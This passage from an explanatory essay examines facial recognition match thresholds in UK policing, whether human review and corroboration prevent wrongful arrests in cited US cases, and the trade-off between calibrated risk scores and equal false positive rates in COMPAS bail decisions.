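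At a threshold of 0.80, the rule predicts nearly three strangers per search, with almost every search returning somebody. But only 56% of searches returned a possible match before the 2024 change, so the rule probably overstates how many strangers are returned, or the police were using a higher threshold.

The racial mix of the database also affects who is wrongly flagged. The test had equal numbers of photographs from each group, but the national database almost certainly does not. If it has the same mix as the arrests, it holds about 84 times as many photographs of white women as the test did, but only about six times as many of Black women. False match rates would rise for both groups, but much more for white women, and the ratio of 100 at a threshold of 0.80 could fall below ten. This rough estimate assumes that false matches come from the same group as the person in the picture. It suggests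 that the test understates the number of false matches in real searches but may overstate the relative disparity.

Picture quality probably affects recall more than anything else. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, and the testers collected them over a few weeks in summer 2022. Police often have only blurred footage, and the stored photograph may be old. BBC News' *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* describes a Scottish case in which officers matched a man's messaging-app picture to a custody photograph taken more than 20 years earlier. Poor or old pictures tend to lower the scores of correct matches, so a threshold of 0.90 could miss far more than the 8% it missed in the test.

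### The month with a higher threshold

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's earlier work that the software returned more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to reconstruct the response. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

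Police made 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, or about 21,000 a month, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. At that rate, the higher threshold left roughly 8,800 more searches a month with no candidate.

The forces complained mainly that they had fewer "investigative leads". Wilding and Boffey found claims in the council's documents that the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of little use. The Home Office defends the system by saying that trained officers review every result before taking any action. Together, these points make a reasonable argument for a low threshold, because an investigator can discard a wrong match but cannot follow up a face that never appears on the list.

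Critics doubt that convenience can justify the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He also argued that incorrect matches waste police time, so a longer list of leads doesn't necessarily improve public safety.

Other critics objected to the secrecy. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use, but the Home Office did disclose that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches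 if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, recall that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false match rate for Black women was at least 9.9%.

By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT as data shows*. Following this advice would probably lower precision, because it would add searches where officers have no particular reason to think the suspect is in the database.

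### How many of the lost leads were correct

The 56% and 14% are shares of searches that returned somebody. They don't show how often that person was the right one, so the drop could mean the police lost thousands of good leads a month or almost none.

The laboratory's results suggest that very few of the lost leads were correct. If the new threshold was no higher than 0.90 and recall was at least 91.9%, as in the test, then at most about 15% of the people searched for were in the database, because only 14% of searches returned anyone (14 divided by 0.919). Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers recall by no more than about 8 points, so the change lost a correct lead in at most about 1.2% of searches (8% of 15%). So about 41 of every 42 searches that lost their candidates would have returned only strangers. Returning to the lower threshold would have added one correct lead for every 34 or so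 lists of strangers.

That calculation holds only if the pictures were as good as the volunteers'. If the footage was poor, many correct matches could have scored below the new threshold, and most of the lost leads might have been correct. The evidence is therefore consistent with anywhere from about 3% to nearly all of the lost leads being correct.

Better records would narrow the range, but Police Scotland, for one, does not collect specific data to assess how effective its searches are, according to Computer Weekly, which cites a review by Scotland's police inspectorate and its biometrics commissioner. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 3,813 searches of the national database by Police Scotland in 2023–24, against 31,078 by the Metropolitan Police. BBC News reports that only 2% of the Scottish force's searches found a potential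 match. Inadequate custody photographs may explain part of the difference between this figure and 56%, but the two figures may also count matches at different stages, such as before and after an officer has looked at them.

The police could measure how many correct matches the higher threshold removes by rerunning old searches at both thresholds, using solved cases in which other evidence, such as DNA, established who was in the picture. Solved cases may have better pictures than unsolved ones, so the result would probably understate the loss, but it would still be much more informative than a count of leads.

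### Better software and the same choice

The laboratory has tested three other products on the same volunteers. Each company uses its own scale for similarity scores, so a threshold of 0.64 in one product has no equivalent in another. A fairer comparison is how many people each product finds at a threshold strict enough to produce no false matches in the test.

| Software | Type of search | Threshold with no false matches | Recall at that threshold |
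|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | Stored photographs | 0.90 | 91.9% |
| NEC | Stored photographs | just above 0.653 | about 99.7% |
| Idemia | Stored photographs | 3,052 to 3,981 | 100% |
| Corsight | Live cameras | 63 | 83.1% |

The NEC figure follows from results in Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using this software without a threshold for stored photographs. In the test, it always ranked the right person first. The highest score for a stranger was 0.653, and 13 of about 4,000 correct matches scored lower. No threshold would have excluded every stranger and kept every correct match, but one just above 0.653 would have come close. Mansfield suggested cutting the list from 200 candidates to about ten. That would remove most of the strangers, but without a threshold, every search for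 someone who isn't in the database would still return about ten strangers.

Corsight's figures come from video of people walking past street cameras, a harder task, so they don't show that its software is worse. They do show that whether software is judged fair can depend on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, Black women had a false match rate of 2.67% against 180,000 photographs. The National Physical Laboratory scaled this down to 0.27% for a watchlist of 18,000 and 0.03% for one of 1,800. Police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), so the laboratory judged the same software at the same threshold inequitable with the watchlist of 18,000 and equitable with the one of 1,800.

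Idemia's software is the planned replacement for Cognitec's. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), strangers scored at most 3,051 and correct matches at least 3,981. With any threshold between those scores, the software found everybody and returned no strangers, so there were no differences between groups.

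The differences return outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the differences by race and sex were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 98.3% of Asian men and 90.2% of Black women. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "without bias", but the test supports that description only at certain thresholds and with good pictures.

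The larger database might also close the gap between strangers' scores and those of correct matches. In the test, cutting the false match rate from 10% to 1% meant raising the threshold by about 480 points. If that pattern continues, a database 106 times as large would raise the highest score for a stranger to about 4,000, just above the lowest score for a correct match. The police could then set the threshold a little higher, since the software still found 99% of people at 6,040. Old photographs and blurred footage are a bigger risk, because the test didn't include them.

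The replacement algorithm is not yet in general use. In December 2025 the Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026, but in November 2026 it announced that forces could adopt it only "from next year". It also promised a watchdog, a code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias, but did not specify a threshold or a maximum error rate. Britain has no legal standard for either, and forces take different approaches, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Unless the new code sets a limit, the police could respond to complaints about lost leads by lowering the threshold, as they did in 2024, and bring back the false matches.

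## Whether human checks make a low threshold safe

The usual defence of a low threshold is that a match is only a lead. An operator and an investigator examine it before anyone acts, and an innocent person whose photograph comes up need never hear about it. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) adds that the investigating officer must consider the other evidence. After tests showed that the Cognitec software was biased, the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reported that the police were confident their training and practices protected the public. On this view, the software should be set for high recall, and people should filter out the false matches.

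The defence holds only if reviewers can tell the right person from a stranger who looks similar, if their mistakes differ from the software's, and if officers look for other evidence before they arrest anyone. It also assumes that being treated as a lead does little harm to an innocent person.

### What a second check adds

If one in ten of the people police search for were in the database, the Cognitec software would have a precision of roughly 25% at a threshold of 0.70, so about 100 of every 400 leads would be right. A reviewer who confirmed 95% of the right leads and 10% of the wrong ones would pass on about 95 right leads and 30 wrong ones, raising precision to about 76%.

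Now suppose the wrong leads are close lookalikes, and the reviewer confirms 40% of them. The reviewer then passes on 95 right leads and 120 wrong ones, and precision is only 44%. A general formula covers both cases:

right confirmed / wrong confirmed = right leads / wrong leads × share of right leads confirmed / share of wrong leads confirmed

The last factor is 9.5 for the first reviewer and about 2.4 for the second. If there are three wrong leads for every right one, the factor must exceed 3 for most confirmed leads to be right.

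The police could also remove strangers by raising the threshold. The table compares the two methods, using the National Physical Laboratory's results for 1,000 searches and again assuming that 100 of the people sought are in the database.

| Threshold and review | Right leads left | Wrong leads left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, no review | 100 | 293 | 25% |
| 0.70, reviewer confirms 10% of wrong leads | 95 | 29 | 76% |
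| 0.80, no review | 99 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.80, reviewer confirms 40% of wrong leads | 94 | 10 | 91% |

Raising the threshold to 0.80 without review leaves fewer wrong leads than a careful review at 0.70, and it loses fewer right ones. The strangers who remain at 0.80 are probably harder to distinguish from the person sought, but even a reviewer who wrongly confirms 40% of them cuts their number by more than half. Review is therefore more useful in addition to a strict threshold than in place of one. The test pictures were sharp. A strict threshold would lose more right leads with blurred footage, but the reviewer would have to work from the same footage.

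### How well people compare faces

Comparing photographs of strangers is harder than most people expect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed people lists of possible matches that an algorithm had picked from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points, which suggests that selection and intensive training help more than routine experience.

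Errors in that experiment included missed matches as well as wrong ones, so the figures don't measure the share of strangers that a police reviewer would confirm. But they make 10% look optimistic for an ordinary reviewer with a difficult list.

The lists are difficult to review because the software searches millions of faces and returns the ones most like the suspect, which removes nearly everyone a person could rule out at a glance. Reviewers also judge the remaining lookalikes on resemblance, so they are likely to misjudge the same faces as the software.

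A bank's fraud inquiry shows how little a second comparison can add when it relies on the same face as the first. Face recognition software suggested Kimberlee Williams as the suspect in a series of withdrawals. A comparison of arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras then "resulted in the identification", according to a bank investigator's memo quoted in a letter from the ACLU (2026), the American civil liberties group. A witness picking the software's candidate out of a line-up is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the software selected that person for looking like the offender.

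Reviewers may also lean towards the machine's answer. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision about whether the faces matched, and were told that it came from a computer or a person. Others saw no label. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether the decision was said to come from a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted people's identifications more than a computer's.

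Volunteers who saw labels were still as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a "match" label lowered their own threshold, meaning they required less resemblance before calling a pair a match.

The effect on precision could be large. Suppose a reviewer's impressions of resemblance follow bell curves, and the software's suggestion lowers the reviewer's threshold by half a standard deviation, an amount chosen only for illustration. A reviewer who would otherwise confirm 95% of right leads and 10% of wrong ones would now confirm about 98% and 22%. Among the 400 leads, precision after review would fall from 76% to 60%.

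People don't always defer to software. Judges sometimes override risk scores, and there is some evidence that police reviewers can be strict. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports 57 positive matches or leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the national database, about 1.5%. If the software returned a candidate in 56% of those searches, as it did across the UK before the 2024 threshold change, reviewers confirmed fewer than 3% of the candidate lists, so they can't have confirmed 10% of the wrong ones. But they may also have rejected some correct ones, and the software could have returned candidates in a much smaller share of Scottish searches.

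Even strict review doesn't remove the racial disparity. At a threshold of 0.80, a reviewer who wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, whatever the person's race, cuts the false match rate from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 0.01% for white women. The rate for Black women is still about 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio would be higher if the reviewer found Black women's faces harder to tell apart, and psychologists have long found that people tend to be worse at recognising faces of other races.

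A police force could test its reviewers by slipping in lists known not to include the right person and counting how often they confirm somebody. Without such a test, it can't know whether that rate is closer to 3% or 40%.

### Whether officers look beyond the photographs

Evidence unrelated to the face can correct mistakes that the software and the reviewer share. The worse reviewer's leads include 95 correct ones and 120 wrong ones. Suppose officers then check where each person was at the time, which clears 90% of the wrong leads and mistakenly clears 5% of the correct ones. About 90 correct leads and 12 wrong ones remain, and precision rises from 44% to 88%. If officers check only half of the leads, precision rises to 58%.

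A November 2026 report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, examined how often this sort of check fails when police forces and the National Crime Agency search stored photographs. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That left people about 216,000 lists of possible matches to review over the year, or about 590 a day.

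Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's account, reports that some investigators did not know that facial recognition results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and required further enquiries. Others knew but did not always make enough enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes a reliable match less likely.

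"Some" and "a small number" don't give a failure rate, and the forces' records may not allow anyone to calculate one. CaraComp reports that police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. The inspectors' findings show that the safeguard isn't dependable, but not that it usually fails. Even if officers wrongly acted on only one list in a thousand, about 216 searches a year would lead to action against an innocent person.

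The data protection regulator, the ICO, found similar weaknesses when it audited five police forces. Compliance was lower for searches of stored photographs than for live face recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO found some good practice but said that "significant improvements are still needed".

### How wrong matches led to arrests

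American lawsuits show in more detail how the checks can fail. The accounts below come largely from the people suing, and courts have not yet tested most of their claims.

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man, so at least one of the two suggestions had to be wrong.

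The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio. It alleges that Kilmer did not investigate further to confirm the match, despite obvious differences in haircut, head shape and facial features. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the man presented the cheque.

In Florida, by contrast, police allegedly had evidence against the match and left it out. Officers were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and a search pointed to Robert Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) lists what the officer who applied for the arrest warrant did not tell the court:

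- The picture used for the search was of low quality.
- Licence plate readers indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident.
- The suspect was supposedly a regular customer at the restaurant, which was implausible for someone from Fort Myers.
- Dillon had firmly denied the accusation, and he had distinctive features that the suspect lacked.

Police arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. If the complaint is right, the officer already had good reasons to doubt the match, so more investigation would not have protected him. The judge who approves a warrant is meant to be another check, but can assess only the evidence that the police supply.

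In a third case, in Reno, Nevada, the complaint says the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest of a man named Killinger should never have happened, because a match required corroboration and there was none. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes the complaint's account.

Counts of such cases differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports nine or more documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026, most of them of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* refers to more than a dozen. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) reports that Dillon's is at least the fifteenth case in the ACLU's tally.

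These are all minimum figures, because a case is counted only if someone learns that a face search led to the arrest, and police do not always disclose it. The handful of known cases among a very large number of searches could mean that the checks nearly always work, but it could also mean that other cases were never counted.

### The Kentucky ruling

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, at this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from being sued unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer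 denies wrongdoing.

According to the complaint, the police department's own policy already treated a match as only a lead. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) also states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the standard for an arrest or a search warrant. The ruling makes an officer who ignores such a rule more likely to have to answer for it in court. This matters because the person who skips a check otherwise suffers almost none of the harm from a wrongful arrest.

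The court has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the claims in a lawsuit are true. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling, and it doesn't settle what counts as corroboration. If an officer's own comparison of the two photographs is enough, the rule will stop few wrongful arrests, because that comparison tends to repeat the software's mistake.

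Police can also lose a case when a court demands corroboration. In Cleveland, Ohio, officers investigating a murder used a Clearview AI face recognition match to get a warrant for Qeyeon Tolbert's home, where they found a gun they said was the murder weapon. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the trial judge threw out the evidence and compared the match to an anonymous tip, which isn't enough for a warrant by itself. The police had not mentioned face recognition in their warrant application, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, and prosecutors appealed.

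If the gun was the murder weapon, the lead was probably right. But an anonymous tip can also be right, and police are free to investigate one until they have enough evidence for a warrant. Treating a match like a tip is sensible because it lets officers investigate on weak grounds but not search a home or make an arrest.

### What being a lead can cost

A false face match does very little harm to an innocent person if a reviewer rejects it within seconds, but far more once officers act on it. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software wrongly matched him to an assault suspect, and clearing his name took two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

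Even a short detention can do lasting harm. British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of stored photographs by November 2025, but Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes one. Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but officers still took him into custody. His neighbours saw him in handcuffs, and he could not work the next day. His job sometimes requires security clearance.

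Choudhury's photograph was in the system only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The second arrest produced a second photograph, and he fears it will lead to more false matches. Each stored photograph gives later searches another chance to pick the same person. Reviewers who treat every lead as a separate case will not notice that some people are matched repeatedly.

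Outside policing, staff may act on a match without any investigation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Acting on false matches, staff confronted customers, made some of them leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. A shop assistant has a few minutes at most and cannot check where the customer was on the day of an earlier theft. A threshold that is tolerable for a detective's list of leads would be far too low in a shop.

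### The crimes that leads solve

The police reply that these searches solve serious crimes, often quickly. According to the Home Office's 2023 factsheet, a search can identify someone in minutes, compared with about 14 days by other methods. In another edition of its *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the Home Office describes a case in which a search identified a man within 10 minutes and police arrested him within 24 hours, early enough to protect the victim. It also describes the case of Phillip Thompson, who admitted 79 burglaries after a search identified him and went to prison for seven years and one month. After the HMICFRS report, Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs' council, said the police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately.

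These benefits are real. In cases like Thompson's, the lead worked as it should, and the match was followed by an admission and a guilty plea. Such results support using face recognition, but they are much weaker support for a low threshold, because a stricter one might have found the same people. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software still found 97.4% of people at a threshold of 0.85.

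A solved crime is evidence for a low threshold only if the right person scored too low for a stricter one. If Thompson, who was responsible for 79 burglaries, scored 0.75, a threshold of 0.80 would have missed him. If he scored 0.95, the police could have caught him with a far stricter threshold and sent reviewers far fewer wrong matches.

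## One threshold or equal error rates for risk scores in bail decisions

A judge at a bail hearing has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or fail to return to court if released before trial. Many American courts give the judge a risk score to help. Face searches, which look for someone who has already committed a crime, wrongly flagged people in some groups more often because the software gave non-matching faces in those groups higher scores. But a risk score can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly flag people in one of them about twice as often.

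### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered its questionnaire when they arrived at the jail. The software, which does not use race as an input, turned the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new offence, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

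In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with later arrests, using a method explained in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
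| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. ProPublica presented this as evidence of bias. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both races, and ProPublica's own precision figures support that. The individual scores were also close to calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

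ProPublica and Northpointe used different denominators, as with the carpenters' aptitude test. For Black defendants, ProPublica divided by the 1,795 who had no new arrest, and Northpointe divided by the 2,174 who were flagged.

These figures describe labels, not detentions, because judges saw the scores but made their own decisions. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in ProPublica's data had inflated the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates or recall, so the racial disparity remains. But correcting it lowers overall precision from 61% to about 52%, so nearly half of all flags were wrong.

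### Why equal precision leads to unequal errors

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. The ratio of correct to wrongful flags is precision / (1 − precision). By the earlier formula, it also equals b / (1 − b) × recall / false positive rate, where b is the base rate. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

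Suppose a screen has 60% precision and 60% recall in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people will reoffend. The screen flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not, so the false positive rate is 40%. In group B, 300 people will reoffend. The screen flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who will not, so the false positive rate is 17%.

Under the formula, both groups can have the same precision and false positive rate if recall differs. Group A's false positive rate would also be 17% if the screen flagged only 26% of its reoffenders instead of 60%. But when base rates differ, an imperfect screen cannot have the same precision, recall and false positive rate in both groups.

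In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest were 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and recall was 1.4 times as high. Precision was slightly higher for Black defendants, which partly offset the effect of those two differences. Together, the three made the false positive rate 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. Some imbalance in false positive rates was therefore unavoidable if flags were to be equally reliable for both groups, although its size depended on the threshold.

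### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, which does not depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

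All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

The proof takes a few lines. In a calibrated system, the average score in a group equals its base rate, b. Let y be the average score of people who will reoffend and x the average score of people who will not, and suppose that x and y are the same in both groups. Then:

b = b × y + (1 − b) × x

This rearranges to b / (1 − b) = x / (1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0).

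Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to a judge's own estimates as well as to software, so abandoning COMPAS would not avoid it.

Equal base rates make the three conditions possible, but they don't guarantee them. One way to meet all three is to give everybody the same score, which gives the judge no information about any particular defendant.

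### The case for one threshold

The theorem doesn't settle which condition to give up. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend a single threshold, and their argument has four steps:

1. A court should detain a defendant before trial only if the violent crime this is expected to prevent outweighs the burden of detention.
2. Neither that burden nor the harm of a crime depends on the defendant's race.
3. The score estimates each defendant's risk as well as the available information allows.
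4. Defendants with the same score should therefore get the same decision.

They prove that, on these assumptions, detaining everyone above one level of risk gives the greatest net benefit. This is the cost rule again, and the cost of detention sets the threshold. They also prove that the best rule with equal false positive rates generally needs a different threshold for each race. A court might, for example, detain white defendants at a risk of 10% and Black defendants at 20%. It would then jail a white defendant with a 15% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk. In the US, such a rule would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that courts apply to racial classifications.

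To estimate what would be lost by requiring equal error rates, the researchers took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and built a new model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years. They then compared several rules for choosing which 30% of the defendants to detain, roughly the share with medium or high COMPAS scores for violence.

| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
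|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

For every 1,000 defendants, a court that equalized false positive rates would detain 42 people whom the single threshold would release, and release 42 riskier people in their place. Released defendants would commit about 7% more violent crimes than under the single threshold.

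A drawback of the single threshold is that courts would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, courts would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

#### Whether the score treats everyone alike

ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk by COMPAS reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. A single cut-off on the score therefore holds women to a stricter standard than men, so someone who wants one threshold for risk should want different cut-offs for men and women. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

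Even a calibrated score can hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who detains anyone with a risk of at least 30%. Black and white defendants reoffend at the same overall rate of 20%. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only Black defendants are detained. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had designed a real score this way, though carelessness could have a similar effect. A court that relies on one threshold therefore needs to check whether the score is calibrated and what information it leaves out.

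### The case for equal error rates

The opposing argument starts from the people who are wrongly detained:

1. Detention seriously harms a defendant who would have committed no crime if released.
2. The state should not impose that mistake much more often on harmless members of one race than on harmless members of another.
3. A group's high base rate is not the fault of its members who don't reoffend, so it cannot justify exposing them to a greater risk of detention.
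4. Courts should therefore keep false positive rates equal, or nearly so, even if this takes different thresholds.

Kleinberg and colleagues give the reason for the second step when they note that harmless people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats equal false positive rates as the kind of fairness due process requires in detention decisions.

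Chouldechova calculated that if a court gives flagged defendants a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between harmless Black and white defendants is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. Suppose that flagged defendants spend 30 days in jail and the others go home. With the Broward County rates, harmless Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 days longer in jail than harmless white ones. Serious charges and long records don't fully explain the gap in false positive rates, because Chouldechova also found it among people charged with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of prior offences.

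#### Equality that helps nobody in the worse-off group

A court can equalise error rates by wrongly detaining fewer people in one group or more people in the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of the second approach, with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. At a threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, about the same as group A's.

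For every 1,000 people in group B, wrongful flags would rise from about 65 to 188, while misses would fall from about 158 to 80. Nothing would change for group A. If the aim of equal error rates is to protect people from wrongful detention, this is a bad way to achieve them. The requirement needs to limit the false positive rate itself as well as the gap between the groups.

#### How much equality has to cost

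The 7% rise in violent crime is an estimate for one county, one model and one detention rate. The trade-off can be much smaller elsewhere. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) used separate thresholds for different groups in four settings where the aim was to offer help or carry out inspections. These settings included mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail and support for students likely to drop out. Using separate thresholds greatly reduced large differences in recall and changed precision by no more than one percentage point.

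Those results may not carry over to bail. The programmes had a fixed number of places, and the adjustments probably swapped people whose risks were similar. The researchers also equalised recall, which suits assistive programmes, and they accept that false positives are likely to be the main concern in a bail decision. Their study is still a good reason to measure how much is lost by equalising error rates in each court instead of assuming that the loss is large.

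*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives. That is true when a better model replaces a worse one, because the better model can reduce both kinds of error. But if the scores stay the same, a court that releases more defendants will nearly always release more who reoffend.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

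A court worried about wrongful detention can raise the threshold for everyone instead of leaving it where it is or setting a separate one for each race.

The table compares three policies for two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each. Everyone has a calibrated score of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Group A has 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100 people at those scores, for a base rate of 50%. Group B has 450, 270, 150, 90 and 40, for a base rate of 30%. The percentages in the table are false positive rates, and the last two columns show the total harm when one kind of error counts as two units and the other as one.

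| Detain people with scores of at least | Wrongful detentions, A | Wrongful detentions, B | Misses, A | Misses, B | Harm if wrongful detentions count double | Harm if misses count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in both groups | 270 (54%) | 106 (15%) | 70 | 126 | 948 | 768 |
| 0.7 in A, 0.5 in B | 70 (14%) | 106 (15%) | 270 | 126 | 748 | 968 |
| 0.7 in both groups | 70 (14%) | 31 (4%) | 270 | 201 | 673 | 1,043 |

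Separate thresholds make the false positive rates almost equal, but they never do less harm than the better single threshold. The court should use 0.7 for everybody if wrongful detentions are the worse error, and 0.5 for everybody if misses are worse. All three policies do the same harm when the two errors are equally bad.

Raising the threshold for both groups protects people in group A from wrongful detention exactly as well as raising it for group A alone, and it also spares 75 people in group B. It leaves group A's false positive rate about three times as high as group B's, so someone who cares about the comparison between groups will still object.

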